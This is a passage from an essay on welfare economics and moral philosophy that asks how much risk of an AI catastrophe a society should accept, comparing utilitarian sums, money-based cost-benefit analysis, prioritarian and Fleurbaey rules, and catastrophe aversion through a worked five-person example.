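People often tell pollsters that they fear a technology and then use it without much thought. Many say in surveys that they are wary of genetically modified food, for example, but eat it happily. On this view, today's answers show only that people can easily imagine the dangers of AI but not its benefits, and they would accept the risk if AI started to cure the diseases their parents are dying of. Even a member of the Australian survey team had doubts about an earlier round of questions, and said in the online discussion of *Australians are concerned about AI risks*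 that they didn't know whether the answers would have changed if the survey had made the trade-offs clearer.

Half of the respondents to the 2025 survey refused even though it named large benefits. This counts against the objection but doesn't refute it, because a line in a questionnaire about 20 extra years is hardly vivid. The survey also doesn't show how many people would have refused if it had offered no benefits, so we can't tell how many accepted because of them.

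The comparison with food also has a weakness. A person who eats genetically modified maize takes a small personal risk that they could avoid by buying something else. Someone who uses a chatbot every day would face almost the same risk of catastrophe if they stopped, so their use does not show that they accept that risk. They can like what AI already does for them and still want governments to slow the development of the next generation of AI.

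Greater familiarity with AI has not made people more relaxed so far. In Lowy Institute's *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits*, 64% of Australians think that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, 12 points more than in 2024. People who know more about AI are not less cautious either. Lundgren and Tallberg found that they support regulation more, and the Future of Life Institute found that they are more likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop advanced AI. (Knowing more may mean little here. Lundgren and Tallberg's test consisted of three factual questions, with face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes as the answers.)

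Public opinion could still change a lot in either direction. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where people's views on regulation have shifted sharply after major events. If AI helped cure dementia, many people might accept more risk from it, and a serious accident might make them accept less.

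## Adding up everyone's expected welfare

A society that knew the highest risk each member would accept would still need a rule for combining those limits into one. Utilitarians add up how well everyone can expect to fare, and go ahead with a project if the total is higher with it than without it. For a long time they did not explain why adding was right. Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify this, and little more in John Stuart Mill's. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) supplied an argument in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*.

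### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument has three premises:

- Each person ranks risky options by expected utility.
- Society also ranks risky options by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
- If everyone finds one option at least as good as another, society ranks it at least as high. If someone also finds it better, society ranks it higher.

Anyone who accepts all three must also accept that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

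U = w1 × u1 + w2 × u2 + … + wn × un

The weights (w) are positive and stay the same from one decision to the next. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

It may seem odd that premises which never mention adding should lead to a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that makes the reason visible. Suppose a medicine would help both A and D from the five-person example, and compare two coin flips. In one, heads gives the medicine to both of them and tails gives it to neither. In the other, heads gives it to A alone and tails to D alone. Each of them has a 50% chance of the medicine either way, so neither minds which coin we flip, and society must not mind either. Because society goes by expected utility, this means that

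½ U(both) + ½ U(neither) = ½ U(A alone) + ½ U(D alone)

If we set U(neither) to zero, the social value of helping both A and D is the value of helping only A plus the value of helping only D. When a choice affects only A, society has to rank the gambles as A does, so social utility must change in proportion to A's utility, and the constant of proportionality is A's weight.

People who think it matters whether A and D share the same fate will object to the coin flips. The proof also uses cases in which A gets something and D does not, whereas an AI catastrophe can't kill one and spare the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this harmless, since we can consider merely possible cases in ethics. Without such cases, a weighted sum of everyone's expected welfare still follows, but more than one set of weights will fit.

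The theorem does not determine the weights. We infer a person's utilities only from their own choices between gambles. If we multiplied all of D's utilities by ten, D would make the same choices but count ten times as much in the sum.

Harsanyi's second argument leads to equal weights. In it, an observer chooses for society while having an equal chance of becoming any of its members, with that person's tastes and circumstances. With five people, the observer has a one-in-five chance of living each life, so they choose the option with the highest average welfare. But the observer still has to judge whether A's life after success would be better than D's, and by how much, so equal weights have no meaning without a common scale for different people's lives.

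### Is it a sum of welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a more basic objection. The utilities in the theorem describe how people rank gambles, and nothing in the premises makes them a measure of how well people's lives go. Weymark (2005) explains in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that, according to this criticism, utilitarianism requires amounts of welfare but utility theory only ranks options from better to worse.

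The cautious version of D values years of life by their square root and so accepts a risk of 13% instead of 25%. Someone who measures welfare in years would say that the project raises D's expected welfare at any risk up to 25%. Under the theorem, society must use D's cautious numbers instead of the years. The result is a sum of such numbers, but Sen denied that they have to measure welfare.

Harsanyi never really answered this. He replied that if society uses these numbers to represent each person's interests, refusing to call them welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, who calls the whole dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", thinks the reply was better than it looks. On this defence, the word "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory provided one, so there was no true amount of welfare for Harsanyi to get wrong. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the idea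 with a comparison from Greaves. We can easily tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to side length, face area or volume.

That seems right about the name but too dismissive of the weights. Anyone who accepts the three premises has to maximise some weighted sum of these utilities, whatever we call it. But the case for weighting everyone equally is that one person's welfare matters as much as another's. If the utilities only measure people's attitudes to gambles, it is hard to see why a unit of A's should count the same as a unit of D's.

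### The collective limit

Assume for now that the value units in the five-person example do measure welfare on a common scale. Society then goes ahead if (1 − p) times the sum of everyone's v1 is at least the sum of everyone's v0, so

collective limit = 1 − (sum of v0)/(sum of v1)

The five lives are worth 183 in total without AI and 282 after success, which gives a limit of 1 − 183/282, or 35.1%.

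We can also write this as an average of the individual limits, because each person's gain is their limit times v1. The collective limit is the sum of all gains divided by the sum of all v1, and therefore

collective limit = (sum of v1 × individual limit)/(sum of v1)

Each person's limit counts in proportion to how good their life would be after success. D, whose life would then be rated 80, has 28% of the weight, and A, whose life would be rated 40, has 14%. The people whose lives would be best after success therefore have the most influence over whether to take the risk, although they aren't necessarily the most willing to take it. In this example, D's large weight lowers the group's limit.

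At a risk of 35%, the project raises A's expected value by 18 and B's by 9, and lowers C's by 2.5, D's by 8 and E's by 16.2. The gains add up to 27 and the losses to 26.7, so a utilitarian would narrowly accept the project, even though three of the five people would refuse it. E's expected loss is about a third of everything E has, and E gets almost nothing in return.

The sum is also sensitive to very large gains for one person. Suppose C owns an AI company, and C's life after success would be worth 150 instead of 50. Nothing changes for the other four, but the collective limit rises from 35.1% to 52.1%, which is more than B, D or E would accept. C's extra gain raises both C's own limit and the weight that limit has in the collective one.

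If there is no ceiling on how good a life can be, the collective limit approaches 100% as C's v1 grows, no matter how much the others stand to lose. Growiec and Prettner find that their single planner stops being cautious about extinction only if utility can grow without limit. In a sum over different people, one person's utility growing without limit would be enough.

### How the scale decides the answer

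The 35.1% figure depends on assuming a common scale. Rescaling one person's numbers changes the collective limit but not that person's own limit. The table shows what happens if we rescale the five people's numbers so that some part of their lives has the same value for everyone.

| What we set equal for everyone | A's share of the weight | E's share of the weight | Collective limit |
|---|---|---|---|
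| Nothing (value units as given) | 14% | 18% | 35.1% |
| Life after success | 20% | 20% | 37.8% |
| Present life | 46% | 10% | 53.7% |
| Gain from success | 3% | 71% | 13.7% |

If life after success is assumed to be equally good for everyone, the group's limit is the plain average of the five limits. That assumption is plausible if AI ends both poverty and ageing. For example, if success gave all five people the 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculation, the differences between them afterwards would be small. Counting everyone's limit equally also looks fair. But if life after success is worth 100 to each of them, A's present life is worth 20, D's 75 and E's 96, so on this scale A's death today counts as a minor loss.

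Setting present lives equal avoids that. Dying today then counts as equally bad for A and D. Many people think about the old and the young this way, and it is close to the OECD's advice not to adjust the value of a life for age. But A's life after success becomes worth five present lives and D's only one and a third, so A gets nearly half of the weight and raises the limit to 53.7%. A rule meant to protect the old therefore exposes everyone else to the risk that suits the oldest person. It also implies that A's life after success would be almost four times as good as D's, and it is hard to see why it would be.

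The equal-gain scale is the least believable because it treats E's tiny improvement as just as valuable as A's extra decades, but it is as consistent with Harsanyi's premises as the other scales. Depending on the weights we choose, the collective limit can be anywhere between E's limit of 3.8% and A's limit of 80%. Unanimity alone implies the same range, because all five people agree to go ahead below 3.8% and all five refuse above 80%.

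So until somebody chooses the weights, the theorem can settle a single yes-or-no decision only when everyone agrees. But it does require a society to use the same weights in all its decisions. If the society gives A's welfare a high weight when it decides about AI, it must give it the same weight when it pays for hospitals.

There are several ways to put people's welfare on a common scale, and each makes its own assumptions. We could count healthy years and treat a year as worth the same to everyone. That rules out the thousandth year adding less than the fiftieth, which matters a great deal if AI might add centuries to people's lives. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as the unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this method counts a more sensitive person as gaining more welfare from the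 same improvement. None of these methods is absurd, but they aren't neutral between A and D either.

### Adding up money instead

Governments mostly avoid these comparisons by using money. In cost-benefit analysis, officials estimate the monetary value of each effect of a policy and add up the results. The UK government's guide to appraising policies, the *Green Book* (2026), tells them to start from market prices and, where no price exists, to use people's behaviour or surveys to estimate what they would pay. The guide counts only the value to UK residents, so a British analysis of an AI project would leave E out if E lived abroad.

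As with the value of a statistical life, what people will pay depends partly on how much they value an extra pound. Adding up willingness to pay therefore gives a weighted sum of utilities, like Harsanyi's, in which each person's weight is one divided by the utility they get from an extra pound. The rich get a higher weight because an extra pound matters less to them.

Suppose B earns half the median income, C earns twice the median, and the other three earn the median. The UK government assumes that the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income raised to the power 1.3, an exponent that plays the same role as γ in Jones's model. An extra pound is then worth about six times as much to B as to C. Their remaining lives are worth nearly the same (30 value units for B and 35 for C), but C would pay about seven times as much as B to avoid the same small risk of death.

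If we weight the five people in this way, C's share in the collective limit rises from 18% to 39% and B's falls from 21% to 8%. The limit moves from 35.1% to 32.3%, because in this example the rich person happens to be fairly cautious. If C owns the AI company, counting in money instead raises the limit, from 52.1% to 61.8%. (These conversions use the value of a pound at each person's present income, which is accurate only for small changes. A gamble on extinction is not a small change, so the figures only illustrate the direction.)

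The differences are far larger between countries. Viscusi and Masterman's average values of a statistical life would make one death in the richest group of countries count as much as 60 in the poorest. Within a country, governments can reduce the problem by using one standard price for everyone, such as a single value for a year of healthy life, but the other benefits of AI would still be measured in ordinary money.

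Distributional weights are a more general correction. The *Green Book* formula for a group is

weight = (national median income/group's median income)^1.3

which gives B a weight of 2.46 and C a weight of 0.41. Multiplying each person's pounds by their weight undoes the advantage of the rich and, if 1.3 is the right exponent, brings the limit back to 35.1%. The weights correct only for differences in income. They have no bearing on whether A's present life should count as much as D's.

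Governments rarely use distributional weights. Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026), in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, examined 907 cost-benefit analyses from 2016 to 2020. Weights appeared in five of the 489 British analyses and in none from the United States or the European Union, although British guidance at the time required officials to justify leaving them out. Most of the five concerned transfers of income between rich and poor, not the kind of regulation that AI would need. The US government first suggested weights in 2023, when it revised its guidance, Circular A-4, but it went back to the 2003 version in January 2025.

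The economist Joseph Cordes reviewed the American revision before it came out and opposed the weights. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) objects that they combine two separate matters, whether a policy creates more than it costs and who benefits, into a single number. Cordes also thinks the evidence for them is weak. Even if an extra dollar matters less to a person as they get richer, it doesn't follow that it matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Cordes would prefer to report who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to politicians.

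Reporting the gains and losses separately is good advice, and the UK government also requires officials to show unweighted results next to weighted ones. But leaving the weights out still involves a judgement about whose welfare counts. As a measure of welfare, an unweighted sum of money assumes that an extra pound does as much good for C as for B, and Cordes offers no evidence for that either. Defenders of the unweighted sum can say that it instead measures whether the winners could pay the losers enough to accept the change, but after a catastrophe there would be nobody left to compensate.

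### Do people have preferences that can be added up?

All of these sums need a number from every person. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that people have such numbers. They ask whether AI systems should pursue humanity's combined preferences, but their objections apply equally to a decision about risk.

They argue that preferences are often incomplete, because some options are so different that a person can neither say which is better nor call them equal. A may have no idea how several extra decades in an unrecognisable world would compare with eight familiar units of life. Adding up welfare can still give an answer when preferences are somewhat incomplete. If everyone's v1 could be up to a quarter higher or lower than the figure in the example, the collective limit lies somewhere between 13.5% and 48.1%. Under the rule, society should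 go ahead if the risk is below that range and refuse if it is above, but the rule gives no answer inside the range, where many of the published estimates of the risk fall.

Preferences also change. D accepts 25% today, but in fifty years D may be in A's position and accept 80%. It isn't obvious which of these preferences the sum should include.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that surveys can collect the wrong kind of preference. Harsanyi's theorem fits best with what people want for themselves, but people who answer a question about AI may instead say what they think is right for everyone. Adding up such answers can count some people twice, which would give less weight to people without loving relatives. In the earlier case where A is D's grandparent, the collective limit rises from 35.1% to 36.5% only because two of the five now care about A's extra years.

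Utilitarians can answer part of this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state the theorem in terms of what is good for people instead of what they prefer, so the sum doesn't change just because someone changes their mind. This also removes the double counting, as long as A's extra years are good only for A. It helps less with incompleteness. If A can't compare eight units of ordinary life with decades in a transformed world, there may be no fact about which is better for A, and an official would have to guess.

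Harsanyi argued that a society that decides consistently and impartially has to act as if it compared different people's welfare, even when it lacks the facts to do so well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim that each comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide, not that comparisons are impossible. The two positions are compatible, as the example shows. At a risk of 20%, the project raises the first four people's expected welfare by 51 in total and lowers E's by 8.4. If the first four count equally, a society that goes ahead is acting as if a unit of E's welfare counts at most about six times as much as a unit of anyone else's, and a society that refuses is acting as if it counts at least that much. A society that refuses can avoid implying such a weight only by rejecting one of Harsanyi's premises, for example because it thinks that E has a right to say no.

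## Giving more weight to the worse off

A utilitarian counts a unit of welfare the same whether it goes to someone who has 8 units or someone who has 60. Prioritarians think it matters more when it goes to the person with 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes the 1991 lecture in which the philosopher Derek Parfit made this view well known. Parfit borrowed an example about a family with a healthy child and a sick child choosing where to live. In the suburbs, the healthy child's life would be worth 25 and the sick child's 9. In the city, where the sick child could get treatment, their lives would be worth 20 and 10. The suburbs have the higher total, 34 against 30, so a parent who chooses the city is giving the sick child priority.

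A prioritarian gives more weight to the worse off because of how badly off they are, whether or not others are doing better, so the view need not involve any belief in equality. Parfit compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived further down.

To make this into a formula, prioritarians put each person's welfare w through a function g before adding:

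total = g(w1) + g(w2) + … + g(wn)

The function always rises, but more and more slowly (it is concave). The square root is a simple example. Raising someone from 4 to 9 adds one to the total, as does raising someone from 64 to 81. A gain of 5 near the bottom therefore counts as much as a gain of 17 higher up.

How steeply the weights should fall is a matter of judgement. With the square root, which is fairly mild, the suburbs still score higher in Parfit's example, by 8.0 to 7.6, and they also score higher with the logarithm. The city scores higher only once the function is about as steep as −1/w, so anyone who thinks the city is clearly right is giving quite strong priority to the worse off.

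### Bostrom's case for going faster

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours developing superintelligence earlier than a utilitarian would choose. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from it, and many of the old and the sick would die before a safer system arrived.

People in the poorest countries have fewer years left on average than people in the richest, and so less reason to wait. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth is over 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. The poorest countries' younger populations narrow the gap in average remaining years but don't close it.

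Bostrom thinks family ties slightly offset this. If the old get extra weight and want their grandchildren to be safe, some of that weight goes to the grandchildren's interests.

The argument is about people's interests, which may differ from what they say they want. The mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65. Bostrom accepts that people with similar prospects can disagree in this way because they have different beliefs about the risk.

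But Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without AI. After a catastrophe, the young and the rich would be no better off than anyone else, and they would have lost the most. Whether this affects the decision depends on when a prioritarian applies the weights.

### Two ways to apply the weights

Under ex ante prioritarianism, we work out each person's expected welfare, apply g to it, and add up the results. Under ex post prioritarianism, we apply g to each person's welfare in each possible outcome, add up the results for that outcome, and then take the expected value of these totals. The order makes no difference for a utilitarian.

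With g as the square root, the five people's lives add up to 29.0 without AI, 37.3 after success and zero after a catastrophe. The two limits are the values of p that solve

ex ante: √(1 − p) × 37.3 = 29.0, so p = 39.4%

ex post: (1 − p) × 37.3 = 29.0, so p = 22.1%

The utilitarian limit of 35.1% lies between them, so the same degree of concern for the worse off can justify accepting either more or less risk than utilitarianism does.

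At a risk of 39.4%, A's expected welfare rises from 8 to 24.2 and B's from 30 to 36.4. C loses 4.7, D loses 11.5 and E loses 18.5. Without weighting, the losses exceed the gains by 12. But A starts so low that A's gain gets much more weight per unit than the others' losses, and the weighted total stays the same. E's loss is the largest, but it gets little weight because E still has an expected 31.5.

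But E will actually have either 52 or nothing, so nobody will have 31.5. Judged ex post, success raises D's square root by 1.2 and a catastrophe lowers it by 7.7, so the loss counts about six and a half times as much as the gain, compared with three times in plain units. The loss counts for more because a catastrophe makes everyone as badly off as the worst-off person could be, where the weights are heaviest.

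The two limits move further apart as the priority gets stronger:

| Weighting g | Ex ante limit | Ex post limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian sum) | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Square root | 39.4% | 22.1% |
| Fourth root | 42.0% | 12.7% |
| Logarithm | 45.0% | 0% |
| −1/w | 58.2% | 0% |

The last two functions go to minus infinity at zero, so the ex post rule forbids any risk. A rule called leximin gives the strongest possible priority to the worst off. It ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off person and uses other people's welfare only to break ties. Applied ex ante, it gives A's own limit of 80%. At that risk, E's expected welfare drops from 50 to 10.4, but A's is still lower, so E's loss does not count.

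Bostrom's argument is close to the ex ante rule because it weights people by their position before anything has happened. In this example, a prioritarian who judges ex post would instead be more cautious than a utilitarian.

### Priority or caution?

A society that gives no extra weight to the worse off could also arrive at the ex post limit of 22.1%. Suppose the value units were years of life, and all five people valued years by their square root, as the cautious version of D did earlier. Their individual limits would be 55% for A, 29% for B, 16% for C, 13% for D and 1.9% for E. A utilitarian who added up the welfare of these cautious people would get the same 22.1% limit.

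Adler and Holtug (2025) show generally, in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, that if people's own interests under risk follow a concave function of their welfare, Harsanyi's other premises lead to a prioritarian ranking with that same function as g. Growiec and Prettner use such a curve to represent caution, and find that their planner may give up transformative AI altogether if the risk of extinction can't be removed. A prioritarian judging ex post could use the same curve and reach the same decision in order to give more weight to the worse off, rather than out of caution.

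The philosopher John Broome has asked whether prioritarianism is a separate view at all, since we could simply call g(w) "welfare" and go back to adding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we should first decide what welfare is, and not adjust the measure to fit the moral ranking we want. That is a good answer in principle, but it is hard to apply to value units, which already include each person's caution. An official who takes the square roots of these units has to be sure that the extra weighting stands for priority to the worse off and does not count caution a second time.

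The difference shows when everyone agrees. Imagine a society of five people who are all exactly like D. Accepting a 20% risk raises each person's expected welfare from 60 to 64, so they all want to go ahead. The ex post rule forbids it, because its limit for this group is 13%. Yet all five have the same welfare in every outcome, so the rule has no worse-off person to protect. If they were as cautious as the square root implies, they would have refused the risk themselves.

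The Pareto objection to judging ex post, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that the rule can reject an option that gives every person better prospects. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve illustrate this with a single patient, whom the encyclopedia calls Anandi. Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances, and has to choose a treatment before finding out which. One treatment would leave Anandi with a welfare of 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The other would leave Anandi at 2 or 10. The second has the higher expected welfare (6 against 5.5), but the ex post rule with square roots recommends the first. That might be right if the two impairments belonged to two different people, one of whom was worse off, but here nobody else has a claim that could compete with Anandi's.

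Some prioritarians reply that priority matters only when people's interests conflict, so it doesn't apply to Anandi or to the five copies of D. The original five people's interests do conflict, so the 22.1% would still hold for them. But on the simplest reading of this reply, a single objector is enough to bring the weights back, so adding one E to a million copies of D would cut the limit from 25% to about 13%.

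### Why judge by prospects?

The best-known argument for judging ex ante comes from the economist Peter Diamond (1967). Suppose that Ann and Bob both want a prize worth 4 that only one of them can have. We could give it to Ann or flip a coin for it. Either way, one of them ends up with 4 and the other with nothing, so utilitarians and ex post prioritarians rate the two options equally. Diamond thought that the coin flip was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. The ex ante rule also ranks the coin flip higher. With square roots, giving the prize to Ann scores 2 and flipping the coin scores 2.8.

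In the same way, if we judge the AI project ex ante, A's chance of a long life counts as a benefit to A even if the project then kills everyone.

This reasoning has a well-known difficulty. If Ann wins the flip, the two have unequal prospects again, which seems to be a reason to flip the coin a second time, and so on without end. Defenders answer that Bob has already had a fair chance, and that later decisions can take this into account. Another response is to count the value of having had a chance as part of Bob's welfare. The coin flip then has a better outcome than giving Ann the prize without a flip, so it can also be better under an ex post rule.

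The coin is also a loose analogy for AI. The coin gives Ann and Bob equal chances of something neither has yet, while the AI project gives A a chance of a long life by endangering the long life that E can already expect.

The ex ante rule has a more serious problem, which an example adapted from the encyclopedia shows. Carlie and Dave can each have 46 for certain, or they can flip a coin that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. Both prefer the coin, which gives each of them an expected value of 50, and the ex ante rule favors it too. But with square roots, 80 for one person and 20 for the other is only as good as 45 each. The ex ante rule therefore recommends an option that a prioritarian is certain to judge worse than 46 each once the coin has landed.

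The ex post rule avoids this only by ruling out a gamble that both people want. Every prioritarian rule has at least one of these problems. Utilitarians avoid both because they see nothing wrong with an outcome of 80 and 20.

### Fleurbaey's criterion

In *Assessing risky social situations* (2010), the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a rule that removes the worst fault of each approach. For every possible outcome, we find the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. We then take the expected value of these levels. For Carlie and Dave, the level is 45 whichever way the coin lands, so the rule ranks 46 each above the coin. When a risk creates no inequality, the rule follows what people want. For the five copies of D, the level is 80 after success and 60 without AI, which gives a limit of 25%, the risk they would all accept.

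For the original five, we average the square roots and then square the result. This gives 33.7 without AI, 55.6 after success and zero after a catastrophe, so

collective limit = 1 − 33.7/55.6 = 39.4%

The limit is higher than the utilitarian one because success would make the five people more equal. Without AI, their average welfare is 36.6, and the inequality between them lowers this to the equivalent of 33.7. After success, A has largely caught up, and an average of 56.4 drops only to 55.6. A catastrophe leaves everyone equal at zero, so the rule adds no extra penalty for it. (Whether it is worse for everyone to die together is a separate matter, and comes next.)

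In this example, the rule gives the same limit as the ex ante one. Everyone has zero welfare after a catastrophe, so a risk p of catastrophe multiplies everyone's expected welfare by 1 − p. Because g is a square root, the equivalent level is also multiplied by 1 − p. It therefore doesn't matter whether we allow for the risk before or after combining people.

Fleurbaey's rule still overrules Carlie and Dave, who both want the coin flip. Fleurbaey defends this by pointing out that they agree only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, the loser would object, and informed preferences should count for more than uninformed ones. This defence does not apply to the five copies of D, because they would still agree with one another if they knew whether AI would succeed or kill them.

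A harder problem is that people whom the decision can't affect may change the answer. If we include a sixth person, who died long ago after a life worth 50, Fleurbaey's rule gives a limit of 34.6% instead of 39.4%. The ex ante and ex post limits stay the same. Fleurbaey recognizes the problem but warns that leaving out the dead would make the answer depend on the date of the decision.

### Are the old worse off than the young?

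All of these calculations treat A as the worst off because A has only 8 units left. But prioritarians usually care about how well a person's whole life goes, and A has already had a long one. Suppose that A is 80, B and C are 45, and D and E are 20, and that each past year was worth one unit. Their whole lives without AI would then be worth 88 for A, 75 for B, 80 for C, 80 for D and 70 for E, which makes A the best off and E the worst off.

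Bostrom considers four ways to score age, which have different implications for how fast to go.

If we measure how well off people are by the years they have left, the old are badly off. Giving their interests more weight favours developing AI faster.

If we measure how badly off people are by the years they have already lived, the young are worse off, which favours delay. Delay might still not be the better choice overall, because the sick and the poor also count as badly off and many of them gain from speed. Bostrom also thinks this measure is mistaken. Suppose a child of 10 and an adult of 20 have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the child has a stronger claim just because the child has lived fewer years so far.

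Scoring people by the total length of their lives treats these two patients equally. In rich countries, it also favours speed. Children can expect decades of medical progress, and people over 100 have already lived longer than most children will, so people now around 80 have the shortest total lives. Far more people are well below 80 than well above it, so on the whole the young count as better off. In poor countries the effect is unclear, because many children die in infancy. If radical life extension is likely to arrive even without superintelligence, the people who would die just before it count as especially unlucky, which is another reason for speed.

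The last possibility is that a life is complete at about 70, so dying earlier is bad but living much longer adds little. This favours a much later date. Extra centuries of life lose most of their value, and the young count as worse off because they have not yet had a complete life. They also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. On a strict version, living past about 70 adds nothing. All five people in the example would reach that age without AI, so only a better quality of life could justify any risk.

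Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. People may see little value in life after 70 because old age now often brings illness, pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. The hospital patients over 80 who would give up so little time for better health also seem to disagree with the full-cup view. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live, and a year later the surviving patients would give up even less time.

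These are good reasons to think that A's extra decades would be worth having, but they don't count against a rival view, fair innings, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote and associates with the philosopher John Harris (1985) and the economist Alan Williams (1997). On this view, everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan, and someone who dies early has been cheated of part of their share. People who would otherwise miss out should therefore have priority for medical care. A defender can agree that A would enjoy another 40 years and still think that D and E, at 20, have a stronger claim to the 50 years that would bring them to 70.

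Bostrom's example of the two patients doesn't count against fair innings either, because both would die at 30 and so fall equally short of a normal life. Bostrom does point out that the standard would presumably rise if people normally lived to 500. After a success, A might be entitled to centuries more. But that would be a claim to share in the benefits once they exist, and it is less clear that A would also have a claim to put D and E at risk to create them.

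We can also apply the square root to the five people's whole lives instead of their remaining years. The utilitarian limit stays at 35.1%, because past years are the same whatever happens. The ex ante limit falls from 39.4% to 33.7%, and Fleurbaey's falls from 39.4% to 32.9%. These two limits no longer match because people who die in a catastrophe still have their past years. The ex post limit rises from 22.1% to 28.3%, because nobody ends up with a lifetime total of zero.

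All three are now below the utilitarian limit, so in this example the case for speed depends on ignoring the years people have already lived. Making A younger does not change this. If A were 60, A's whole life would be worth 68 without AI, the lowest of the five, but the ex ante limit would still be only 34.4%. That risk would lower E's expected lifetime total from 70 to 54 and raise A's to 86, so E would then have the strongest claim to priority.

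## Whether dying together is worse than dying separately

Jones's model, like any sum of everyone's expected welfare, treats a 10% risk that everyone dies together as no worse than an independent 10% risk for each person, because each person's odds are the same. In a world of eight billion people, the independent risks would kill about 800 million, while the shared risk would kill either everyone or no one. Anyone who thinks one of these is worse must base that view on something the sum leaves out.

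*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) gives one example of a reason to keep people apart when they face a risk and one of a reason to keep them together. The US president and vice president do not fly together, because the country needs one of them to survive. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that if a family of four can choose among four planes and knows that one is defective, but not which, they should all board the same plane. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, and flying together makes it much less likely that some of them will have to mourn the others.

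Bereavement counts against independent risk. Someone with 20 close friends and relatives would have an 88% chance of losing at least one of them, while a common catastrophe would leave nobody to grieve. The president's travel rule is the better guide only if something important depends on some people surviving.

### Fairness and shared fates

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that a wish to spread risk fairly can lead to a preference for shared fates. Suppose Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, and we could instead give each of them an independent 50% risk. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but the second arrangement is fairer. It also makes the number of deaths uncertain, with a 25% chance of none, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. If society cares only about the number of deaths and gives n deaths the value u(n), preferring the fairer arrangement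 means that

¼ u(0) + ½ u(1) + ¼ u(2) > u(1)

Subtracting ½ u(1) from both sides and doubling gives

½ u(0) + ½ u(2) > u(1)

Society must therefore also prefer a coin flip that either saves or kills both Ann and Bob over the certain death of one of them. Catastrophe aversion is the opposite preference, since it favors the option in which the number of deaths varies less when the expected number is the same.

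The weak point is the assumption that only the number of deaths matters, which is odd for a society that started out caring about who bears the risk. We could also flip a coin to decide which of the two dies, which would give each a 50% risk with no chance of losing both. Keeney's result does not cover this case because it assumes independent risks. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich argue in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this assumption limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes. Fairness can't settle the case of the eight billion either, since everyone's risk is 10% in both versions.

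### What people prefer

*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton et al., 1982) tested the conflict that Keeney described. Participants chose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group and a small independent risk for each member. When the group had 100 members, 100 of the 118 participants approved of the certain death, the catastrophe-averse answer. But in a later replication, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

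Most other studies also find little catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich collected, 13 show a preference for the option where the number of deaths varies more, three show aversion to it and three are mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, 67% of people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

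These answers depend on the wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

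Most of the studies also concern risks to fewer than 1,000 people, so everyone else survives in every outcome. They are evidence against a general dislike of large accidents, but they provide little evidence about how people view extinction.

Government practice varies too. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life, so it is neutral about whether people die together or separately. Several European countries limit how often accidents of a given size may happen, and some of these limits are catastrophe-averse. For example, an accident that kills ten times as many people might have to be 100 times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits have little theory behind them.

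### Rules that distinguish the two risks

Economists have proposed rules that do treat common and independent risks differently. Bommier and Zuber (2008), whose rule Rheinberger and Treich describe, multiply where utilitarians add. The value of an outcome is

(1 − (1 − εu1) × (1 − εu2) × … × (1 − εun))/ε

where u1 to un are people's welfare levels and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the aversion. Suppose two people's lives are worth 1 each and ε is 0.5. One survivor is then worth 1, but two survivors are worth only 1.5. A coin flip between two survivors and none is worth 0.75, which is less than the value of one certain survivor. With a negative ε, the preference is reversed.

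The table shows what this rule and the earlier ones give for the five-person example. The prioritarian rules and Fleurbaey's rule use square roots, and ε is set to 0.0025 only for illustration.

| Rule | Limit if the risk is independent | Limit if the risk is common |
|---|---|---|
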